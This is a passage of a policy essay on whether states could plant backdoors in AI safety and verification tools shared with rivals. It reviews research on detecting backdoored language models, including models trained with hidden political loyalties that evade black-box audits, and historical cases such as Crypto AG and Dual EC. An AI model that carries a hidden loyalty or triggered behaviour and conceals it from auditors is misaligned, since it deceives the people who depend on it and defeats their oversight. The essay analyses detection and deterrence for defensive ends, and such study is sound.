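Choosing at random which locks to take apart helps the recipient find a backdoor. Suppose the supplier delivers 100 locks, 10 of them altered, and the recipient takes apart 20 chosen at random. The chance that those 20 include at least one altered lock is 90%. If the engineers recognise an altered lock only half the time, the chance that they find one falls to about two-thirds. At the same recognition rate, it falls to 10% if the supplier has altered only one of the 100 locks, but the supplier then has a switch in only one warhead and cannot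 be sure which one.

All of this assumes that the recipient has a trustworthy design to compare the device with. A feature that appears in the official drawings under an innocent name would be in all 100 locks, so dismantling more of them would not help. A recipient that can make the device itself is better off asking for the drawings, because it would then only have to check the design, which is easier.

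### Model weights

Safety tools that are themselves AI models are the hardest to inspect, because nobody can find a hidden rule by reading the weights. An inspector has to search for the input that triggers the backdoor without knowing what it looks like.

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to question the model and see how it behaves. Banerjee and Aarne, in their paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judge this inadequate and unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. Experiments mostly support their view. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger gave language models of three sizes, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, a hidden loyalty to one politician. In the right circumstances, the models acted on it about 70% of the time. Lamerton and Roger then tried five standard methods of drawing out a hidden objective, with 30 attempts for each.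 The detection rate was 0% for every method and model, even when the auditors knew which circumstances activated the loyalty. It rose, to 17% at best, only when they knew whom the model served.

The 17% is the fairer comparison, because a state that inspects a rival's tool already knows whom a backdoor would serve. That rate is still low, and for three further versions of the middle-sized model it was 3% at most. An auditor who knows exactly what to look for may also find signs of a backdoor in a clean model. When told everything, an automated auditor saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, but a clean model of the smallest size produced loyal-looking answers in 70%.

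Repeated testing makes a backdoor somewhat more likely to be found. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions. Across six backdoored models, the test found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers repeated the same prompt. If the rounds were independent, a hundred of them would have an 89% chance of finding a trigger. But the rate varied widely between models and was 7% for one and zero for another. The test also raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds with clean models. At that rate, a hundred rounds would wrongly flag about one clean model in six.

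Inspectors are better at finding backdoors when they can examine the model's weights, as anyone who receives the whole file can. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without knowing in advance what the trigger is or what it does. Backdoored models tend to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then scores phrases from these fragments by how strongly each disturbs the model's internal workings, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

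A catch rate of 88% would deter most suppliers if it carried over to real safety tools, but it may not. The testers planted the backdoors themselves, and no rival was trying to beat the scanner. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of the scanner's basic premise on a different backdoor, which responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt had anything to do with it. The scanner correctly passed all thirteen clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%, and a false alarm could end an honest exchange.

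If the supplier built its tool by adjusting a public model, the recipient can compare the two and examine only what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method caught all 50 backdoored models in one set of trials. At first it also flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings, but correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. The models were small, however, and the margin between clean and backdoored ones narrowed when the method was tried on models other than the one used to develop it. Detecting a backdoor was also easier than identifying its trigger. A recipient that couldn't identify the trigger would have a high score on a statistical test but no way to demonstrate the backdoor to others, which may be enough for it to reject the tool but not to convince third countries.

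A supplier that wanted to be trusted could share the training data and method instead of the weights, and let the recipient train its own copy. For a small monitoring model, this might not cost much. The recipient could then inspect the data, which people and programs can read. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of their training conversations for signs of trouble, and it picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely. Banerjee and Aarne are less hopeful about inspecting data and know of no technique that catches the best-disguised poisoning. They do regard exactly repeatable training as promising. It would let an auditor confirm that a given dataset produces given weights, so the supplier could not show the recipient one dataset and train on another.

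None of these methods can prove that a model has no backdoor. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors, and Matsuoka thinks the Microsoft scanner cannot certify a large one. Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors would escape any practical test. This uncertainty does not rule out deterrence, because a 10% chance of being caught can deter a supplier. Certainty matters more to the recipient, which has to decide whether to connect the model to its weapons.

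### Exposure through use

A backdoor that escapes inspection may still be discovered when it activates. Banerjee illustrates the trade-off between reach and secrecy with a coding model that writes insecure software. If the model did so whenever it recognised an American project, somebody would probably notice during testing. If it did so only in response to one obscure phrase, it would be much harder to catch, but it would affect only software that contained the phrase.

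A backdoor in a program that evaluates air-defence models is also harder to find when it hides a narrower set of failures. If the program hides failures on every tenth type of aircraft, the recipient will find in its first exercises that the models do worse in the field than in the tests. But if it hides them only for aircraft with one particular marking, the recipient won't discover this in exercises unless someone happens to paint that marking on a plane. The supplier then has a narrow advantage that might last until a war.

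Some backdoors also hide their own effects. Banerjee notes that Stuxnet changed how Iran's centrifuges ran while showing operators normal readings. A recipient can protect itself by using more than one source of readings. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and have the systems check one another. A military could likewise run a foreign monitor alongside a simpler one of its own and investigate whenever the two disagree.

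Another way to look for a backdoor is to monitor the model's internal signals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues attached a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to the internal signals of a model with a known backdoor. Although the probe had never seen the trigger, it achieved an AUROC of over 99%, which here is the chance that an input with the trigger gets a higher score than one without it. Lamerton and Roger caution that nobody yet knows whether such probes would work on a model whose maker had trained it to evade them.

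A probe warns of a backdoor only when the trigger arrives, which for a spying backdoor may be years into its use. The supplier of a kill switch will send the signal when war has begun or is about to, which is about the worst time for the recipient to find out. But if the probe can block the signal as well as report it, the supplier has revealed its backdoor and gained nothing. A supplier that suspects the recipient of running probes must therefore value the switch less, even though the chance of discovery in peacetime has not changed.

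Isolating a model similarly makes a spying backdoor close to worthless, though it may never expose the backdoor. Matsuoka points out that a model on a network with no outside connection cannot send anything out, whatever its weights contain. Isolation does little against a backdoor that gives false assurance, because that needs no connection.

### Open development and bug bounties

States can also raise the chance of discovery by developing a tool in the open and paying large bug bounties to outsiders who find flaws in it. Bucknall and colleagues propose this for verification tools. It suits them well because both states have to trust the same tool, and the code that counts computing operations need not contain anyone's weapon secrets. A program that tests how well drones recognise tanks would be harder to publish, because the test images show what each side is worried about.

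A hidden flaw is more likely to be found when more people look for it. If 200 outsiders examine the meter and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is 18%. This assumes that their chances are independent, but experts who learned the same methods tend to overlook the same things. Public reviewers examined HAWK for two years without finding a weakness that an AI model later found.

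The HAWK search cost about $100,000, so an outsider who expects one such search in ten to succeed needs a bounty of more than $1 million to make it worth starting. A search is less likely to succeed if the tool is honest and well made, so getting people to examine such a tool takes an even larger bounty. Governments that spend billions on the weapons the tool protects can afford this. The bounty should cover any serious flaw, deliberate or not, because the finder usually cannot tell which it is.

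The supplier has so much to lose that it could probably pay a finder more than the prize to stay quiet. But it would have to pay the next finder too, and each payment would add another person who knows the secret and has shown a willingness to sell it.

A high chance of discovery should make a supplier less willing to insert a backdoor and the recipient more willing to believe that there is none. How much a search that finds nothing reassures the recipient depends on how good the search is. Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 20% chance that a monitoring model contains a backdoor. If it scans the model with a method that catches 36 out of 41 backdoors and never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing, its estimate should fall to 3%. If it only questions the model, with a 17% chance of catching a backdoor, and finds nothing, its estimate should barely fall, to about 17%.

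The recipient can measure how good its search is. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI companies plant known bad examples in their training data to check that their filters catch them. Similarly, one team in a recipient's military could plant harmless flaws in a copy of the tool for another team to find. If the second team finds 15 out of 20, it has a rough estimate of its skill. Its chance of finding a real backdoor is probably lower, since a rival's experts may hide things better than colleagues do. A government that published such results would also show suppliers how well it can detect flaws.

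If the two states publish the meter's source code but the supplier delivers the finished device, the device may run different code from what the bounty hunters inspected. To benefit from their inspection, the recipient would have to compile the public code itself and load it onto hardware it trusts.

### Flaws that could be mistakes

A recipient that finds a flaw still has to show that the supplier put it there on purpose. Anthropic's attack on HAWK, for instance, proved that a weakness existed but not how it got there.

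A supplier of AI models can plead accident even more easily, because behaviour that looks like a backdoor can appear without anyone intending it. Banerjee describes how Grok 4, a model from xAI, dropped its safety rules when a prompt contained the name of a researcher known for defeating such rules. The researcher's posts had ended up in the training data, and Banerjee knows of no evidence that this was a deliberate attack. Microsoft also mentions triggers that developers add as fingerprints to identify a model as theirs. A supplier caught with a strange trigger could claim that it was an accident or a fingerprint, and sometimes the claim would be true.

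A supplier that can pass a backdoor off as a mistake may install one it would otherwise leave out. Suppose the spying backdoor is worth 1 a year to the supplier, and the supplier would lose 20 if the backdoor were proved deliberate. The recipient has a 12% chance each year of finding the flaw. If every find proved intent, the supplier would expect to lose 2.4 a year and would leave the backdoor out. If only one find in four proves intent, h is 3%, the expected loss is 0.6 a year, and the backdoor is worth installing. In the other three cases the supplier apologises, sends a repaired version and loses its access, but little else. When few finds prove intent, better inspection alone shortens the life of backdoors more than it deters suppliers from installing them.

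Some evidence can show that a flaw was deliberate. One suspicious mistake proves little, but three in the same tool that all help the same government are harder to explain as accidents. A repair that fixes the reported flaw but opens another is even more suspicious. The best proof is usually a document or a witness from the supplier's side, so a leak, even if unlikely, can matter a great deal once inspectors have found something odd.

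Two states could also agree beforehand to hold a supplier responsible for any serious flaw it did not disclose, whether or not the flaw was deliberate. A supplier could then no longer avoid blame by passing off a backdoor as a programmer's mistake. But an honest supplier would also be liable for real mistakes, and might decide that it was safer not to share the tool.

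## Intelligence agencies that took the risk

The backdoor in Crypto AG's cipher machines is well documented. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company, which sold to more than 120 countries. The agencies weakened the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018.

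Journalists revealed the details in February 2020 after obtaining two internal histories, one completed by the CIA in 2004 and one by German intelligence officers giving their side. The main American news report is a Washington Post story, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Both histories come from people who were proud of the operation, so their claims of success call for some caution. But the two agree on the essentials, even though the Germans wrote theirs partly to correct the Americans, as Dover and Aldrich point out in *Cryptography and the Global South*.

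### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, designed a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. By the early 1950s he had a better one, which American codebreakers could not easily break. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, he agreed with his old friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. Everyone else would get older and weaker models, and the United States would pay him for the lost sales. In 1960 the CIA put the arrangement in writing.

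Until 1963, Hagelin was mostly just withholding his best work. That year, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, agreed to rewrite the machines' instruction manuals. Different customers would get different ideas of how to use the machines securely, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the fullest technical account. A customer who faithfully follows bad instructions can be as exposed as one with a bad machine, even though written procedures look like a hard place to hide a backdoor.

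Electronics allowed the NSA to go further. An electronic cipher machine of this kind produces a long stream of apparently random characters and combines it with the message. The receiving machine produces the same stream and removes it. If the stream repeats, a codebreaker can line up two stretches of encrypted text that used the same part of it, cancel out the stream and start to recover both messages. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a circuit could produce a stream that looked random but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The NSA then designed the inner workings of the H-460, Crypto AG's first electronic machine. Codebreakers still had to intercept each message and use computing power to break it, but decryption that might have taken months could take seconds.

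By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80 and wanted to sell. French and German intelligence proposed to buy the company, and the CIA joined the Germans on condition that they leave out the French. The two agencies signed their agreement in Munich in 1970, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). They paid 25 million Swiss francs, a little under $6 million at the time. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shares that carried no names, and only one member of the new board knew about the CIA. If anybody asked awkward questions, the German company Siemens, which advised Crypto AG on its designs, could pose as the owner.

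### What the backdoor was worth

Crypto Museum gives figures from the leaked histories that suggest how much more the NSA could read because of the weakened machines. In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. It estimated that without Crypto AG it would have read 29% at most. By about 1980 it could read 96% of intercepted traffic from the company's electronic machines, compared with about 7% from the new machines of Gretag, a Swiss rival that it did not control. These are the agencies' own estimates, but the gain over what the NSA could have read anyway is the right thing to measure.

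The NSA read Egypt's messages during the Camp David peace talks of 1978. When Iran held American diplomats hostage a year later, President Carter often called the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, to ask how Tehran was reacting to the latest proposals. Inman told the Post that the NSA could answer about 85% of the time, because Iran and the Algerian mediators both used Crypto AG's machines. In 1989 the Vatican's messages revealed the hiding place of Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom American troops were hunting.

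The victims also funded the operation for years. Sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the two agencies shared the profits. A government that gives away a safety tool does not earn this kind of income.

The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because both suspected the company's ties to the West. The United States still learned something about the two countries from the messages of other countries that dealt with them.

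### Customers who found the flaws

The agencies expected customers to look for weaknesses. According to the Daily Herald, they eventually decided that the usual statistical tests should not detect a rigged algorithm, and that the weakness, if found, should pass for a mistake in the design or in the way the customer used the machine.

The second rule proved essential. By 1976 Italy and Egypt had both found the weakness in the H-460 and demanded an explanation. Crypto AG gave each customer an improved algorithm, which the NSA could still break with more computing power. In early 1979 Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know who owned the company, worked out how to break its newest machines with only 100 characters of known text. The NSA quickly designed a repair. That June the Argentine navy found the same flaw and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires, where it accepted the repair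 he offered. According to Crypto Museum, the Argentines really wanted to use the flaw against their neighbours, and wanted a promise that the company would not warn those countries.

Argentina complained again after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. This time the company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the agencies had recruited to design weaknesses that were harder to detect. Widman said that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that the main cipher machine was unbreakable, and the Argentines kept buying from the company.

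These customers often found flaws but could not show that anybody had planted them. In the earlier example, a supplier could accept a 12% yearly chance of discovery if only one discovery in four proved intent, and in the cases above, none did. Each discovery led to an uncomfortable meeting and some computing time for the supplier, and the customer usually received another weak machine.

The company's own engineers were a greater danger, since they could see that outsiders kept replacing good algorithms with worse ones. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, fixed the Syrian army's machines, and the NSA could no longer read Syria's messages. The chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977. This alarmed the CIA, which would have preferred to keep him on the payroll because he had guessed the secret. The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain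 unwitting". Caflisch designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. The company had built 50 machines with the algorithm before managers noticed, and they sold those machines to banks.

### Warnings in public

Anyone who read widely could have suspected Crypto AG long before 2020. Friedman left his papers, including decades of letters to Hagelin, to a library in Virginia. The biographer Ronald Clark drew on them in 1977 and hinted at a secret purpose behind Friedman's trips to Europe. In 1982 the journalist James Bamford pointed to Crypto AG by name. The company dismissed this as rumour, and Dover and Aldrich note that the publicity did the operation little harm.

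The next warning came in April 1986, when President Ronald Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin about the bombing of a discotheque. His speech showed that the Americans had read Libya's cables. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG's machines and questioned one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, about them, but it kept buying from the company.

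In March 1992 Iran arrested Bühler, who knew nothing about the company's owners, and held him for nine months. The BND supplied $1 million for his bail after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half. The Post presents the arrest as Iran finally acting on its suspicions. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* disputes this. The charges concerned spying, bribery and alcohol, and the Iranians never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted someone to trade for an Iranian in a Swiss prison. Iran resumed its purchases almost at once, which fits Crypto Museum's account better.

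The arrest still damaged the operation, because the company dismissed Bühler after his return and he took his suspicions to the press. In March 1994 he and Frutiger claimed on television that German and American agencies had manipulated the machines. The Swiss police investigated and found no grounds to continue, but their investigation may have been compromised. According to Crypto Museum, a Swiss military intelligence official had told the CIA that he could ensure that any official inquiry found no manipulation. In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published details of a 1975 design meeting that an NSA cryptographer had attended. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts around this time, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia.

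But the operation survived for another two decades. *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* (Schneier, 2008) described the affair as one that European newspapers had covered about ten years earlier. When the CIA's history came out, Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that only the documents were new. Specialists had treated the backdoor as common knowledge for years while governments kept enciphering messages with the machines.

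### Why so many stayed

Replacing a cipher system was expensive, and a new one might be no safer. Egypt, for example, eventually turned to an Austrian company, Mils Electronic, which Western intelligence also controlled. Gretag sold secure machines, but the agencies spread stories to discredit them. They also bribed buyers, and one Crypto AG executive flew to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches in his luggage.

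Some governments may have known that the Americans were listening and accepted it. Dover and Aldrich think this was probably true of Argentina, which worried more about Chile, and they say that Pakistan worried more about India. On this view, the machine still did most of what the customer wanted, because it stopped neighbouring states from reading the customer's messages. Argentina's calculation went wrong in 1982, when the United States passed intelligence to Britain.

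Customers also took comfort from one another. Andreas Linde, a Swedish businessman who bought the company's foreign business in 2018, had heard the rumours but told the Post that he discounted them because so many governments had contracts with the company and had presumably tested its products. If every customer reasons like this, a long list of customers is weak evidence that the products are secure. The same could happen with a widely shared program for testing AI models if each military assumes that another has read the code.

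Several states knew or guessed that Crypto AG's cipher machines were backdoored and had no reason to reveal it. Britain, Sweden, France, Israel, Denmark, the Netherlands and the Soviet Union all learned to read some of the machines' traffic. According to Dover and Aldrich, the KGB got its best intelligence during the Lebanon crisis of the 1980s from the cables of people such as the Greek ambassador, who used a Crypto AG machine. A third state that discovers a backdoor can exploit it only as long as the victim does not find out, so even a rival agency may keep the secret. The threat to the supplier therefore comes mainly from the recipient and from people who want the truth to be public.

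### Why Germany left and the CIA stayed

From 1992, the two owners of Crypto AG faced the same scandal and made opposite choices. Their responses are the closest thing on record to a test of whether fear of discovery deters a state.

Accounts date the German exit to either 1993 or 1994 because the partners agreed on the sale in 1993 and completed it in 1994. The Post dates the agreement to 9 September 1993 and gives the price as $17 million. Crypto Museum describes a memorandum signed that December, an advance payment of $12 million and a final transfer of the shares on 30 June 1994.

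Dover and Aldrich attribute Germany's decision to leave the operation to fear that the whole story would come out. Dobson's *Operation Rubicon* (2020) puts more weight on strategy. After reunification, Germany saw its future in a closer Europe, and spying on Italy and Greece no longer suited it. Crypto AG's profits, which the BND had used to pay for other operations, were also disappearing, and the company would soon need money from its owners. A shorter account by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, also called *Operation Rubicon*, cites Germany's new image, the money and the Bühler case, which had nearly exposed the operation.

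The variables in the earlier model all shifted in favor of leaving at the same time. The Bühler affair raised the yearly chance of discovery, h. European integration raised the harm from discovery, C, because the victims included Germany's closest partners. The end of the Cold War and the company's losses lowered the yearly gain, v. Any one of these changes might have been enough to make Germany leave.

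Two details suggest that exposure mattered in its own right. First, Germany gave up its ownership of Crypto AG, which would have been the most embarrassing part if newspapers had reported it, but still wanted to read the messages. The terms of the sale promised it a continued share of the intelligence. BND officers later complained that the Americans had changed some of the algorithms to shut them out, and that they kept up only with help from Sweden. Germany would hardly have gone to this trouble if the intelligence had lost its value. Second, the BND withdrew at about the same time from a small German cipher company, TeleSecurity Timmann, and left it to the Americans. Crypto Museum attributes this withdrawal to fear of exposure after Bühler's arrest, and Crypto AG's poor finances cannot explain it.

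Money probably still played a part, since the sale spared Germany the coming subsidies. But the CIA, which had a larger budget and fewer qualms about spying on allies, covered the same losses. Suppose that both partners gained 1 a year and saw a 4% yearly chance of discovery. Each would break even if it expected to lose 25 from discovery. If Germany expected to lose 30 and the United States 20, Germany would leave and the United States would stay. The same chance of discovery can therefore deter one supplier and not another, so a recipient has to know a good deal about its supplier before it can assume that fear of discovery will deter it.

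Deterrence also depends on who makes the decision. According to the BND's history, senior officers regretted leaving the operation and blamed the politicians. The officers valued the intelligence, while the politicians would have had to explain the operation to the Italian and Greek governments. Fear of discovery deterred Germany because elected leaders knew about the operation and could end it. According to Dover and Aldrich, the secretary of state was the only person in the US State Department who knew how the operation worked. The department that would have had to calm angry allies could therefore barely take part in the decision.

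### The exposure of 2020

Fear of discovery does not seem to have been the CIA's main reason for selling Crypto AG's assets in 2018. By then governments could get strong encryption in ordinary software, and the company had needed American money to survive since the 1990s. The sale brought in an estimated $50 million to $70 million.

The story broke two years later. The Swiss government suspended the export licence of Crypto International, Linde's new company, which had bought the old brand and customers. By July 2020 the company was preparing to lay off 83 of its 85 employees. In November a parliamentary inquiry reported that the Swiss government had known about the operation since at least 1993 and had used intelligence from it. The inquiry also found that the CIA had controlled a second Swiss company that sold rigged equipment. Swiss television identified that company as Omnisec.

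The exposure came at a nearly ideal time for the CIA. The gains had already ended, most of the people responsible had retired or died, and Switzerland faced the inquiry. A supplier that expects its secret to last as long as the tool is useful has less to fear than C suggests. The same would be true if the recipient stopped using a backdoored monitor before anyone found the backdoor.

A single case cannot support an estimate of the yearly rate of discovery, especially one famous for having lasted so long. One conclusive discovery in about fifty years would work out to 2% a year, well below the 5% at which the spying backdoor in the earlier example broke even.

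### A standard with a secret number

The NSA was also responsible for a backdoor in a public standard. Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four approved ways of generating them. The NSA had promoted the one with the backdoor, called Dual EC.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which mathematicians have a rule for adding points. To multiply a point by a number means to add it to itself that many times. Computers do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards and find the number. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it calculates sQ and releases most of the digits of one coordinate as its random output. It then uses sP to make its next secret number. Now suppose that somebody knows a number d such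 that P = dQ. This person sees the output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits and recovers sQ. Multiplying by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the generator's next secret number. All later output follows from that, and so do the keys that the software makes from it. Whoever chose the points could have picked Q and d first and calculated P from them. Everybody else would see two ordinary points.

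In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, explained this at a conference. They were careful not to accuse anyone, since they could show that such a d existed but not that anybody had it. Inspecting the points could not settle that question, because honestly chosen points look the same as rigged ones. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product that needed US government certification had to use the published ones.

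Experts advised against Dual EC, yet it remained an approved standard for another six years. RSA Security, an American company, kept it as the default generator in a widely used encryption toolkit from 2004 until 2013. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards, and they pointed to Dual EC. NIST promptly told people to stop using it and withdrew it in 2014. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

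Nobody has published the number d, so the case against the NSA rests on the leaked documents and on how well the design would have served the agency. Still, few specialists doubt that the NSA planted a backdoor. Researchers examining the published standard found the possible backdoor about a year after it came out, but their suspicion came close to being confirmed only after the leak. The reaction then spread well beyond the one generator, as buyers grew wary of American technology in general and foreign experts later resisted ciphers that the NSA had designed.

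Dual EC also shows how an outsider can take over a backdoor. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used the generator in its firewalls, but with its own point Q. In 2012 intruders broke into the company's source code and replaced that Q with another. They presumably knew the matching d, which would have let them decrypt private traffic through customers' firewalls. Juniper's design should have scrambled the output with a second generator, but a programming error skipped this step. The company did not announce the tampering until December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a hacking group linked to the Chinese government.

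The intruders made their own backdoor in Dual EC by changing one number in the code, and the new point looked no more suspicious than the one it replaced. The design had seemed to protect against this, because only the holder of d could use the original backdoor and an outsider had no practical way to calculate d. The intruders did not need d once they could substitute a point of their own. The supplier of a drone monitor with a secret trigger would run a similar risk, because a terrorist group that could alter the monitor's software could substitute its own trigger without learning the original.

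### When discovery costs little or even helps

In the early 1980s the United States wanted the Soviet Union to distrust the Western technology it acquired, so the argument for restraint, which assumes that a supplier wants the recipient's trust, did not apply. France had passed on files from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, that listed the technology Soviet agents were trying to steal or secretly buy. Gus Weiss, an official on the National Security Council staff, suggested letting the Soviets have the technology with flaws added. Weiss later wrote in the CIA's in-house journal that doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, faulty turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

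In a 2004 memoir, Weiss's former colleague Thomas Reed made the more dramatic claim that sabotaged control software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The claim remains disputed. No public document confirms it, a former KGB officer from the region denied it, and Weiss's article mentions no explosion.

Weiss thought the plan would work even if the Soviets found out, because they would then distrust everything else they had stolen. In the formula, this makes C negative, so discovery becomes a second benefit. The Soviet Union could also hardly complain in public, because it had stolen the goods. A government that shares a safety tool normally wants the rival to keep using it, so discovery would harm its aims. But a supplier that secretly hoped to slow a rival's AI programme might not mind if the rival stopped trusting its own test software and had to check everything again.

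Israeli intelligence hid explosives in pager batteries and sold the pagers through front companies. It always meant to reveal this backdoor by detonating the explosives. On 17 September 2024 thousands of the pagers blew up in Lebanon and Syria, most in the hands of members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Two months later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

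Israel and Hezbollah were already exchanging fire, so there was no trust or trade to lose. Discovery mattered only if it came before the attack. Axios reported at the time that Israel detonated the pagers when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to find the explosives. Fear of discovery hurried the supplier instead of restraining it, which is a disturbing precedent for a kill switch in a weapon. If a recipient grew suspicious during a crisis and began taking its drone monitors apart, the supplier would have to use the switch soon or lose it, so the inspection might help start the war.

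### How far the record applies to safety tools

None of these cases involved one government giving another a tool to prevent accidents. Crypto AG sold its machines as a seemingly neutral Swiss company, and its owners spent heavily to stay hidden. A government that receives a safety tool from a rival knows who supplied it.

The CIA also had one less reason for restraint than a state sharing safety tools, because it had no shared safety benefit to protect. It lost nothing when a customer's cipher failed, and a customer with a good cipher would have been harder to spy on.

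Dual EC is a closer match. A government agency published it openly as a protective standard, and American companies relied on it too. If most specialists have read the leaked documents correctly, the NSA backdoored it despite the risk to the government's reputation and to its own citizens. But the NSA could hide its backdoor more easily than the supplier of a finished lock could, because examining the two curve points in the standard doesn't reveal whether they were chosen to create one.

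Most of Crypto AG's customers had few cryptographers and little money for alternatives, unlike a nuclear-armed rival. The Soviet Union and China, the two rivals that mattered most to the United States, never bought a machine. The record therefore contains no case of a great power installing its main rival's security equipment and then inspecting it for decades. Such a recipient might find more than Argentina did, or it might refuse the tool.

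The known cases are also a biased sample. An agency that considers a backdoor and decides against it produces no scandal or success to report, so even if fear of discovery had stopped nineteen planned backdoors out of twenty, historians would be writing about the twentieth. Backdoors that nobody has found are missing too. Omnisec's ties to the CIA came to light only in 2020, and the leaked files mention another secretly owned company that Crypto Museum does not name. The known cases therefore cannot show how often states decide against a backdoor, or how often they install one without being discovered.

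The Crypto AG files do show a few instances of restraint, because they record the arguments behind the operation. In the 1950s American officials wanted to ask Hagelin to let them doctor his machines, but Friedman stopped them because he thought Hagelin would refuse. When Friedman proposed buying the company in 1957, opponents at the NSA said the purchase was not worth the risk and that they could probably break some of the new machines anyway. They weighed the danger of the operation against what it would add, much as the argument for restraint supposes. In 1970, when Hagelin was about to retire and electronic ciphers were spreading, the NSA supported the purchase.

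## What exposure has cost, and who paid

If Crypto AG's secret had come out early, its owners would have lost a source of intelligence but no shared effort to prevent accidents or wars. American intelligence had more to lose when it later used two protective activities as cover, the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s and a vaccination drive in Pakistan in 2011. Neither case involved giving a rival a lock for its warheads, but the inspectors needed access to weapons sites and the vaccinators to people's homes, much as a safety tool needs access to the weapon it protects.

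### Antennas in the inspectors' relay stations

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, had to verify that Iraq complied, except on nuclear weapons. It eventually used cameras to monitor more than 300 arms installations and research sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

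The American technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives, according to *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman 1999), a Washington Post article that relied largely on unnamed officials. They hid antennas in the relay stations to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Most of the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. To keep headquarters from interfering, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation, but it did not tell either of the two diplomats who successively led the commission.

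The backdoor was used for spying, but the cameras kept working as a verification tool. The officials behind it told Gellman that they had considered the risk that discovery would discredit international arms control, and had accepted it because so much was at stake in Iraq and discovery was so unlikely. The argument for restraint relies on a similar calculation, but these officials decided in favour of the backdoor.

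The hidden antennas stayed out of the newspapers for three years. Even if the chance of discovery were only 5% a year, the chance of exposure within three years would be 14%, so one exposure does not prove that the officials misjudged the odds. But the NSA had a warning in May 1997, when Britain asked it about a message intercepted from an Iranian agent in Baghdad. The agent had noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. Britain got no explanation. UNSCOM's own technicians had noticed strange bursts of radio whenever American spy planes flew over.

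Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe the story. He said Iraqi counterintelligence agents were always taking the relay stations apart and would have spotted anything that did not belong. If Gellman's sources were right, the Iraqis either missed the antennas or kept quiet about them.

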